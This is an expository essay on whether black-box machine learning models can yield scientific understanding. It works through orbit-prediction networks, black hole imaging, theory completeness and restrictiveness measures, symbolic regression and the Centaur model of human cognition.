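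Restricting the network's input to two positions builds in a central assumption of Newton's mechanics, that a planet's future depends only on its current position and velocity. The network still had to learn how the force changes with distance, so the researchers supplied the form of the equation and the network learned one of its terms from the data. Universal differential equations, which put a neural network inside a mechanistic model, also combine a specified form with learned terms. A researcher who did not know the right form could try many input lengths, but would need some reason other than forecast error to prefer the shortest.

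The simulations also never vary the star's mass, which appears in Newton's law of gravitation but not in Kepler's laws. Liu and colleagues set GM, the gravitational constant times the star's mass, to 1 in every orbit, so the force at a given distance from the star was always the same. Their network could represent that force perfectly without representing the mass, and it would have no basis for predicting what happens when the mass doubles.

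Two positions would not be enough to determine the period if the star's mass varied, as it did in Vafa and colleagues' data. They give the planet's location and velocity, but a planet can pass through the same point at the same velocity around a light star or a heavy one. A third position shows how much the path has bent, and therefore how strongly the star pulls. A stronger test would train a network with three or more positions on stars of different masses, then check whether changing the network's internal estimate of the mass changes the predicted period by the right amount.

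### Recordings and experiments

Sometimes the data cannot identify the law, whatever network an analyst uses. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance. If the two forces are equally strong at some distance, a planet can follow the same circular orbit at that distance, at the same speed, under either law. Even an endless, perfectly accurate recording of that orbit could not show which law is true.

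A different experiment, releasing the object from rest at distance 2, can distinguish the two laws. Gravity would accelerate the object at 1/4 and the spring-like force at 2, so after 0.4 units of time the two laws predict distances from the centre that differ by 0.138. Suppose each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two laws are equally likely beforehand. Choosing the law that fits better would then be wrong about 25% of the time after one release, but only about 1.5% of the time after ten.

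Yuan and Liu prove that, under certain conditions, researchers can recover a law to any desired accuracy if and only if, for every pair of candidate laws, some available experiment can tell the two apart. They also calculate how many measurements researchers need if they know only that the law is reasonably smooth. For an object moving in a plane, which has two coordinates of position and two of velocity, halving the squared error takes about 16 times as many measurements. If the researchers already know the formula and need to estimate only a few parameters, it usually takes about twice as many.

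Most of the planets in Vafa and colleagues' data moved on ellipses, at varying distances from the star, and many systems had several planets. Unlike the circular orbit, the data therefore contained a good deal of information about how gravity depends on distance, but the network could forecast accurately without having that information in the form of a relation between gravity and distance.

Language models that can run experiments provide a different comparison. Vafa and colleagues gave three of them, including OpenAI's o3, the path of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying what the values were. Most of their predictions were poor. In *DiscoverPhysics*, a later benchmark of simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, models choose experiments and write down the law they infer. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) includes an example in which Claude Opus 4.7 had 16 rounds of experiments in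 a two-dimensional world. It proposed that an object accelerates towards a source at

p₁/(2πp₂r)

and interpreted p₁ as the strength of the source and p₂ as the object's inertia. Both parameters have a physical meaning that a scientist can test by changing one of them. The model had probably read about this force during its training, though, so the example doesn't show that a network can find such parameters from data alone.

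### Understanding a model and understanding the world

Whether a network without an explicit law can provide understanding depends partly on what understanding is. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes an undemanding definition that can apply to machines. A system understands a property of a thing if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, is stably connected to the thing, and predicts reliably. The network that fits ellipses would qualify to some degree. Freeborn calls the understanding of current networks "fractured" because it tends to consist of many locally reliable pieces. Newton's laws, by contrast, cover cannonballs and planets with the same few principles.

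Scientists usually want to understand the phenomenon they study, and some philosophers think that networks make this harder. Florian Boge argues that such models predict without explaining, and he distinguishes opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it has learned. The second is more serious for a scientist. The builder of a traditional model decides what each part represents, so the model comes with an explanation. A trained network may predict correctly without anyone knowing which feature of the world its predictions depend on.

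Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists have to give up some understanding to gain accuracy. In the 1980s, researchers estimated arm movements from brain activity with a simple formula they knew was inaccurate. Later neural networks predicted the movements better, but Chirimuuta argues that the networks' equations, even if written out, would have too many terms to give a scientist a feel for how the system behaves.

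Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that this confuses understanding a model with understanding a phenomenon. In their view, people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they can predict it roughly without exact calculation, answer many kinds of questions about it, and say how to control it. A complicated model may help with all three, even if it takes a lot of work to interpret.

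In Crook and Kästner's example, five factors determine some behaviour. Bob's model adds up two of them, and he understands it perfectly. Alice's model has all five, but she forgets the last one and sometimes mixes up the multipliers. Suppose the correct formula is 0.8f₁ + 0.9f₂ + 0.7f₃ + 0.2f₄ + 0.1f₅ and every factor is 10. The true answer is 27, Bob predicts 20, and Alice predicts 26 if her only mistake is to forget the last factor. Crook and Kästner conclude that Alice understands the behaviour better, although she understands her model less well.

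The example shows that a simple model is not always the best route to understanding, but we can learn little about black boxes from it, because Alice knows that her inputs correspond to the real factors. Boge worries about a model whose parts are not known to correspond to anything.

Crook and Kästner describe a study of working memory that is better evidence for their view. Leo Kozachkov and colleagues trained networks to remember items despite distractions. Some of the networks included a mechanism that temporarily strengthens or weakens connections after use, as happens in the brain, and others did not. Both kinds coped with distractions, but those with the mechanism lost performance more gradually when the researchers removed connections, and their activity was more like that of a monkey's prefrontal cortex. The researchers learned this by changing one component with a known biological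 meaning and observing the effect, much as they would in an experiment on animals, without having to interpret individual weights.

### Weak links

The philosopher Emily Sullivan instead argues that link uncertainty, not opacity, keeps a model from providing understanding. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) quotes Sullivan's description of link uncertainty as a "lack of scientific and empirical evidence supporting the link" between the model and the phenomenon. For example, people recognize objects mainly by shape, whereas many image-recognition networks rely more on texture. A neuroscientist who understood such a network completely could still be wrong to assume that human vision works the same way.

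The orbit experiments show that evidence for a model has to be specific to the claim being made about it. There was excellent evidence that Vafa and colleagues' network could predict the positions of planets, but this was no evidence that it represented the forces on them. A scientist who asks whether a model is well supported, without saying for what purpose, could easily mistake the first kind of evidence for the second.

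### Black hole imaging

Astronomy allows a more demanding comparison of the two views because it uses opaque methods where the truth is hard to check. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to produce images of black holes. The data are so sparse that many different images fit them, so algorithms have to fill the gaps. Analysis is also slow. The first image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 was published in 2019 using data from 2017, and an image from the 2018 data did not appear until 2024. Machine learning could speed up the analysis.

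Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can trust an opaque method under four conditions:

1. The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers keep track of the biases that their choices introduce.
3. They first test the method on cases that other methods have already studied.
4. In new territory, the results agree with those of independent methods.

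A search for asteroids in images from the Hubble Space Telescope meets the first three fairly well. Volunteers marked about 1,500 asteroid trails, and a neural network trained on their work found 2,487 more candidates in the archive. Astronomers checked these and confirmed 1,701, or 68%. They didn't need to know how the network recognized a trail, because they could look at the images themselves.

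The PRIMO algorithm is a better test of Sullivan's view, because its opacity stays the same while the evidence for the link changes. PRIMO learned from 30,720 images of simulated black holes which fine details tend to accompany which broad features, and it produced an image of the M87 black hole twice as sharp as the original. It does not use a neural network and is easier to inspect than one. Astronomers have simulations that match the observations of M87. PRIMO can still recover black hole images after training on quite different pictures, although less efficiently.

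For Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, the link is much weaker. The Event Horizon Telescope team compared simulations with eleven observed properties, such as its size and how quickly its brightness varies. No simulation matched all eleven. Six seemed to at first, but each failed at least one test when the team ran it for longer. PRIMO would therefore be less trustworthy for Sagittarius A* than for M87, which supports Sullivan's view because the algorithm is equally readable in both cases.

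The simulations contain physical equations and parameters with a clear meaning, such as the black hole's mass and spin, but the team could not tell whether the mismatch came from missing physics, a faulty measurement or a numerical error. A model can have scientifically meaningful parameters and still be so complicated that nobody knows why it fails.

Another of Doboszewski and Elder's examples favours Boge. Researchers trained a network on simulated universes to estimate a universe's matter density from the properties of a single galaxy, and it was accurate to about 10%. But a network trained on simulations made with one piece of software failed on those made with another, and vice versa. Because the networks were opaque, the researchers could not easily tell which differences between the simulations had caused the failures, or whether either network would work for the real universe. Opacity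 may do little harm while a method works and others can check it, but it makes an unreliable method harder to repair.

The four conditions mainly concern whether a result can be trusted. The asteroid network located asteroids without explaining why they were there. In new areas, the fourth condition requires agreement with other methods, so a discovery that only a black box could make would remain unconfirmed. Doboszewski and Elder accept this, and would consider a claim based mainly on machine learning unreliable without independent evidence or some other argument for it. Their case is strongest for black boxes used as fast instruments, and Boge's concern about explanation applies mostly to other uses.

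### Building a model without domain theory

*Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, by Termine, Ratti and Facchini, argues that researchers can build an accurate machine learning model without any theory of the subject it will be used for, though they cannot use it in science without one. The paper compares such models with the SIR model of an epidemic. Nobody could write down the SIR equations without some idea of how infections spread, and that idea gives the transmission and recovery rates their meaning. The procedure for fitting a neural network, by contrast, is the same for epidemics and financial markets. A researcher could retrain a network that detects signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans on scans of knees, and use it to detect arthritis without learning anything about joints.

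Termine and colleagues accept that theory can enter through the data, since scientists decide what to measure and how to label it. They call this "theory-infection" and distinguish it from using theory to build the model. They also accept that some networks use theory. The designers of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, drew on knowledge of how proteins fold. They claim only that accurate prediction does not require such knowledge.

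Vafa and colleagues' network treated coordinates like words and still predicted orbits extremely well, which suggests that a network can be accurate on new cases from the same distribution as its training data without built-in physics. But getting a network to represent forces required a restriction taken from physics. The first of Doboszewski and Elder's conditions also requires theory, because someone has to decide which black holes are physically reasonable before choosing the training images. Termine and colleagues would count that as preparing the data, which they treat as separate from building the model. This distinction matters less to a scientist who wants reliable results under new conditions, since the choice of training data may determine whether the model is reliable there.

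Interpreting Liu and colleagues' network also required theory. To find out whether it represented forces, they had to calculate the true forces from Newton's law and look for them in the network's activity. Someone who had never heard of force could have trained the same network but would not have known what to look for.

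## Using black boxes to build better interpretable theories

A scientist can use an accurate black box to improve an interpretable theory, even if she doesn't know what to look for inside the black box. She can compare their predictions, study the cases where the theory does worse, and revise the theory until it predicts about as well as the black box. She then draws her conclusions from the theory and keeps the black box as a tool.

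### How much a theory misses

A theory's prediction error is hard to judge alone, because part of it is noise that no model could remove. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore compare the theory with a naive rule and with the best learner available:

completeness = (naive rule's error − theory's error) / (naive rule's error − best learner's error)

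If the naive rule has an error of 10, the theory has an error of 6, and the best learner has an error of 5, then the theory achieves 4 of the 5 points of possible improvement and is 80% complete.

They applied the measure to a study in which 179 students in Zurich valued 50 lotteries, each with two possible outcomes. For each lottery, a student stated the sure amount that seemed equally good. The naive rule predicts the lottery's average payout. Expected utility theory is the earlier model of lotteries with the risk-aversion parameter α, which replaces each prize z by z^α. Prospect theory also replaces the probability p of a prize by a weight

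w(p) = ηp^γ / [ηp^γ + (1 − p)^γ]

With the fitted values, η = 0.5 and γ = 0.525, a 5% chance gets a weight of about 10% and a 95% chance gets a weight of only 70%. The best learner is a lookup table that predicts the average answer to each lottery in the training data.

| Rule | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
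| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

A better formula with the same inputs could hardly improve on prospect theory here. The typical error is still about 8 units of money because students value the same lottery differently. A researcher who wants better predictions therefore needs information about the students. There was much more room for a better theory when Fudenberg and colleagues asked people to make up sequences of coin tosses, because the best theory of the mistakes people make was only 24% complete.

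Completeness depends on the other two models in the comparison. In the example with errors of 10, 6 and 5, a new learner with an error of 4 would reduce the theory's completeness from 80% to 67%, even though the theory itself had not changed. The lookup table makes no prediction for a 51st lottery. The 95% therefore describes how well prospect theory accounts for answers to these 50 lotteries, and it could be lower for others.

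### Whether a theory would fit anything

Prospect theory may be 95% complete because it describes how people choose, or because its formula is flexible enough to fit almost any answers. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, tested this by fitting the theory to 100 randomly generated sets of valuations for the 25 lotteries that involve only gains. Each valuation had to lie between the lottery's two prizes, and a clearly better lottery could not receive a lower valuation than a worse one. For each set, they divided the error of the best-fitting version of the theory by the error of the naive rule. The average ratio is the theory's restrictiveness, which is 0 if the theory fits every set perfectly and 1 if it fits them no better than the naive rule.

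| Parameters estimated | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| α, γ and η | 95% | 0.29 |
| γ and η | 91% | 0.49 |
| α and γ | 84% | 0.43 |
| α only (expected utility) | 18% | 0.81 |

With all three parameters, prospect theory is on average 71% complete for hypothetical valuations, so its success with the real ones is partly due to flexibility. Removing α lowers completeness on the real valuations by only four percentage points and makes the theory much more restrictive, so most of its useful content is in how it weights probabilities. Counting parameters would not have shown this, because the version with γ and η is both more complete and more restrictive than the other two-parameter version.

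The score depends, however, on the distribution researchers choose for the random data. When Fudenberg and colleagues slightly varied the distribution from which they drew the valuations, the score for the three-parameter version ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. They consider the result robust, but a range that wide makes small differences between theories hard to interpret.

Both measures let the analyst choose the parameter values that fit best. If parameters keep their values from one study to the next, published values should also predict well. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) checked this with the same data by drawing parameter values at random from distributions based on the earlier literature. Prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted, and expected utility kept 85%. Disappointment aversion kept 3%, so nearly all of its apparent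 success came from fitting.

The published values also ruled out most of the behaviour that the formulas alone allow. With those values, prospect theory was about as restrictive as disappointment aversion and predicted far better. Much of these theories' content about human behaviour is therefore in their parameter values, which an analyst discards by re-estimating them in every study.

### Learning from a theory's mistakes

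When a theory is incomplete, the cases that only the black box predicts correctly can suggest what is missing. Liang describes an example from her work with Drew Fudenberg on how people play a game for the first time. A simple theory assumes that each player expects the opponent to choose at random and picks the action with the highest average payoff. A machine learning algorithm predicted better, so Liang and Fudenberg examined the games that the algorithm predicted correctly and the theory did not. In those games, people played as if they were risk-averse.

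Suppose one action pays 30 whatever the opponent does, and another pays 0, 0 or 96 depending on the opponent's move. The second has the higher average, 32, so the simple theory predicts that people will choose it. But if people value money by its square root, the first action is worth 5.5 and the second averages only 3.3. Fudenberg and Liang added a parameter for risk aversion, and the extended theory then predicted as well as the algorithm and also did well with new games. The new parameter was easy to interpret because risk aversion already had a meaning in economics.

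In a second case from Liang's review, Hirasawa and colleagues studied repeated play of one game, for which a leading theory of learning was only about 30% complete. Importance measures for the black box suggested that players sorted their possible actions into two classes and switched between actions within the same class more often than random play would produce. With this pattern added, the theory predicted as accurately as the black box. The importance measures only had to suggest a hypothesis, which the researchers then tested by checking whether it improved the theory's predictions.

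Replacing an accurate black box with an equally accurate theory is useful in practice if the theory transfers better to new settings. Liang reports that Andrews and colleagues trained models of risky choice in one setting and tested them in another. Economic models predicted better than black boxes across settings when the lotteries differed, although black boxes predicted better within a setting. This is more direct evidence that readable models transfer than Efron's comparison of newborns with prostate patients, because it tests both kinds of model on the same change, but it comes from only one field.

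### Searching for formulas

In those two examples, a person had to notice the pattern. Symbolic regression, the search that produced five different laws of gravity in the orbit experiments, leaves this step to a computer. The program stores each formula as a tree of inputs, constants and operations. It typically starts with many random formulas, estimates the constants in each and discards the formulas that fit worst. It then alters the rest, for instance by replacing a plus sign with a multiplication sign or swapping branches between two formulas, and repeats the process many times.

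Since a longer formula can nearly always fit the data more closely, the program minimizes something like

error + λ × number of symbols

Suppose a formula with 5 symbols has an error of 0.10 and one with 20 symbols has an error of 0.08. With λ at 0.001, their scores are 0.105 and 0.100, so the longer formula scores better. With λ at 0.002, their scores are 0.110 and 0.120, so the shorter one does. The data don't determine the right λ, so many programs report the best formula of each length and let the analyst decide when extra symbols no longer improve the fit enough.

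An analyst can search for an interpretable theory using a black box's predictions instead of the original data. The predictions contain less noise, and the analyst can request them for any inputs. But the resulting theory will also reproduce the black box's mistakes.

Another option is to make the network so small that a person can plot everything it stores. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries numbers from each step to the next. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) fitted networks with one to four such numbers to the choices of humans and animals in reward-learning tasks. These networks often predicted the choices better than standard cognitive models did.

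When a model stores only one number, an analyst can plot how much a reward changes that number against its current value. In the learning model from the butterfly and box tasks, a reward changes the value V by α(1 − V), so the plot is a straight line with a slope of −α. For example, if α is 0.1, the change is 0.08 when V is 0.2 and 0.02 when V is 0.8. A curved plot would show that no single learning rate describes the person. Because the stored number has an arbitrary scale, it is safer to plot the odds of choosing an option, which mean the same thing in every model.

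### Models written by language models

Most random changes to a formula make it worse. A language model can propose changes that a researcher might consider, because its training data include much of the scientific literature. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes how the language model writes a theory of behaviour as a short program, which software then runs and fits to human or animal data. People can read the theory because it is ordinary code.

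*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs, to model how humans and language models play repeated rounds of rock, paper, scissors. The researchers interpreted the simplest program that fitted well instead of the one that fitted best. They regard such programs as hypotheses about how players decide and do not claim that the programs describe the true mechanism.

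A program can fit well and still make no sense as psychology, for example by predicting that people will choose an option less often after it has been rewarded. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) added two checks to the search. One rejects models with an invalid structure, and the other removes redundant parameters so that the data can identify the rest. In three behavioural tasks, the resulting models predicted about as well as models designed for each task. Without the structural checks, the search tended to produce models that violated known constraints on behaviour and had less consistent links with other measures of people's cognition. Prediction error would not necessarily have revealed these failures.

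### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur, the most disputed black box in this field, from the open language model Llama 3.1. They described 160 psychological experiments in words, including every choice each participant made, for a total of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained additional weights, equal to 0.15% of the number in Llama, to predict the choices of 90% of the participants in each experiment, and tested the model on the other 10%.

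Centaur predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where such a model was available. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the cognitive models. The typical probability assigned to the choice a person made was therefore 64% for Centaur and 57% for the cognitive models.

It also predicted behaviour in experiments that were not in the training data. In a gambling task with three options, it typically assigned a probability of 66% to the option the participant chose. The cognitive model, using parameters from a similar task with two options, typically assigned 38%, little better than the 33% from guessing.

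The comparison gave Centaur one advantage. Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with a single set of parameters for all participants, so the model could not, for example, use different learning rates for fast and slow learners. Centaur received each person's earlier choices and could use them to adapt its predictions.

#### From black box to readable model

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a theory. In the experiment they chose, people compared two products, each with a positive or negative rating from four experts of differing reliability. The researchers first used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation of the participants' choices. According to this explanation, people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties.

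They turned this rule into a formal model and measured its fit by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the number of fitted parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, so lower is better. The rule fitted better than the three strategies in the original study, but its AIC was 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. In all the choices that only Centaur predicted, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting the ratings and following the best expert. This model was still interpretable, and its AIC of 71.7 was about the same as Centaur's.

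The result depends on one small experiment. AIC penalizes parameters, but it does not account for the researchers inspecting these participants' choices before deciding on the final formula. A test on new participants would be more convincing.

#### The objections

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues praise the collection of experiments but argue that successful prediction is not explanation. They also object that Centaur lacks the basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's in the team's tests.

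*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model like Centaur could probably learn almost any data with statistical regularities. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but a network could fit data in which they did. This objection about restrictiveness is correct for the network before training, but once its weights are fixed, Centaur makes definite predictions. It correctly predicted other people's moves in economic games 64% of the time, but the moves of an artificial player with matched statistics only 35% of the time. Human participants had also found the artificial player harder to predict. Centaur still lacks a statement of which behaviour it rules out and why.

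Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the text that Centaur received in the four tasks where it had done best. When they deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer J, Centaur still predicted better than the cognitive models in all four tasks. In two tasks, it did so even when the text contained only the sequence of choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions.

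The test with the false instruction is weak evidence for this. The text still included the participant's real choices, which plainly did not follow the instruction, so a good predictor should have ignored it too. The result with choices alone is more informative, and suggests that part of Centaur's advantage comes from picking up participants' habits, such as repeating or alternating answers. Those habits are real features of human behaviour, and a readable model could represent them with one more parameter. Centaur also predicted worse in all the altered conditions than with the full text, so it made some use of the rest of the information.

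#### The reply

Binz largely accepts the main objection. He told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", and that he hopes it will serve as a benchmark for new theories. *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, the announcement from his institute, Helmholtz Munich, makes a stronger claim, crediting the team with a model that combines transparent explanation and reliable prediction. The case study supports Binz's more modest claim, because the explanation came from the weighted average of two rules, while Centaur showed which choices the first rule had failed to predict.

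### Whether cheap theories make black boxes unnecessary

One practical reason for choosing a black box is that an accurate readable model may take an expert months to build, and the attempt may fail. Freiesleben and colleagues similarly argued that scientists cannot always wait for such a model. If software can write and test hundreds of candidate models in a day, this reason is much weaker for problems with a few recognizable inputs, such as most choice experiments.

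Using black boxes to build interpretable theories does not weaken the case for black boxes in images or sound, where nobody can write a short formula in terms of pixels or audio samples. It also does not help when the best readable model is clearly less accurate and only accuracy matters. There are still few examples of an automatically proposed model matching a strong black box, and in Binz and colleagues' case a person made the decisive revision.

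Testing also becomes more important when models are easy to build. Suppose software tries 1,000 models, none better than the existing theory, and chance alone produces differences in test error with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the differences are independent, the best candidate will appear to improve on the theory by about 0.03. A researcher can detect that this improvement is due to chance only by using data not used in the search.

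A black box is useful even to a researcher who only wants a readable theory. Without Centaur's AIC of 72.5 for comparison, researchers would not have known that a model with an AIC of 181.7 left so much to explain.

### Telling a law from a convenient formula

A short formula that fits well, and even predicts new cases, can still be an accident. In the 18th century, astronomers noticed that the planets' distances from the Sun, in astronomical units, roughly follow

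0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars, 4 for Jupiter and 5 for Saturn. Uranus, discovered in 1781, was at 19.2, close to the predicted 19.6. The asteroid Ceres then turned up at 2.8, exactly where the formula had a gap. But Neptune, discovered in 1846, is at 30.1 instead of 38.8. Kepler's relation between a planet's distance and its period held for Neptune as well, and it also holds for the moons of Jupiter with a different constant, which Newton's theory explains by Jupiter's mass. A symbolic regression on the planets known in 1800 could have found both formulas, and a penalty on length would not have rejected the wrong one.

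Making a formula readable and identifiable does not solve this problem either. In *Behavior Learning (BL)*, Ma, Liang and Li (2026) describe a class of models whose parts can each be read as someone maximizing a benefit within limits. One version is also identifiable. When fitted to Boston house prices, such a model describes a typical buyer with preferences, a budget and beliefs. But Ma and colleagues prove that these models can approximate any continuous pattern if they have enough parts, so a good fit is no evidence that buyers reason this way.

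The same formula can also have more than one interpretation. Binz and colleagues conclude from the product experiment that people combine two simple rules rather than computing a weighted sum of the experts' ratings. Counting gives the four experts weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and following the best expert gives them 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. But if a person's score for a product is 20% counting and 80% following the best expert, that score is also a weighted sum of the ratings, with weights of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3.

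It is also close to what a good statistician would do. If the experts are right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the best weights are proportional to the log odds of being right, which gives relative weights of 1, 0.63, 0.39 and 0.18. People's choices in this experiment could therefore look nearly the same whether they were mixing two crude rules or weighing the evidence almost perfectly.

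A different experiment could distinguish the two interpretations by using four experts who are right 75%, 74%, 73% and 72% of the time. Someone who weighs the evidence should give them almost equal weights, from 1 down to 0.86. Someone who mixes the two rules in the same proportions as before should still use 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, because those rules depend only on the experts' ranking.
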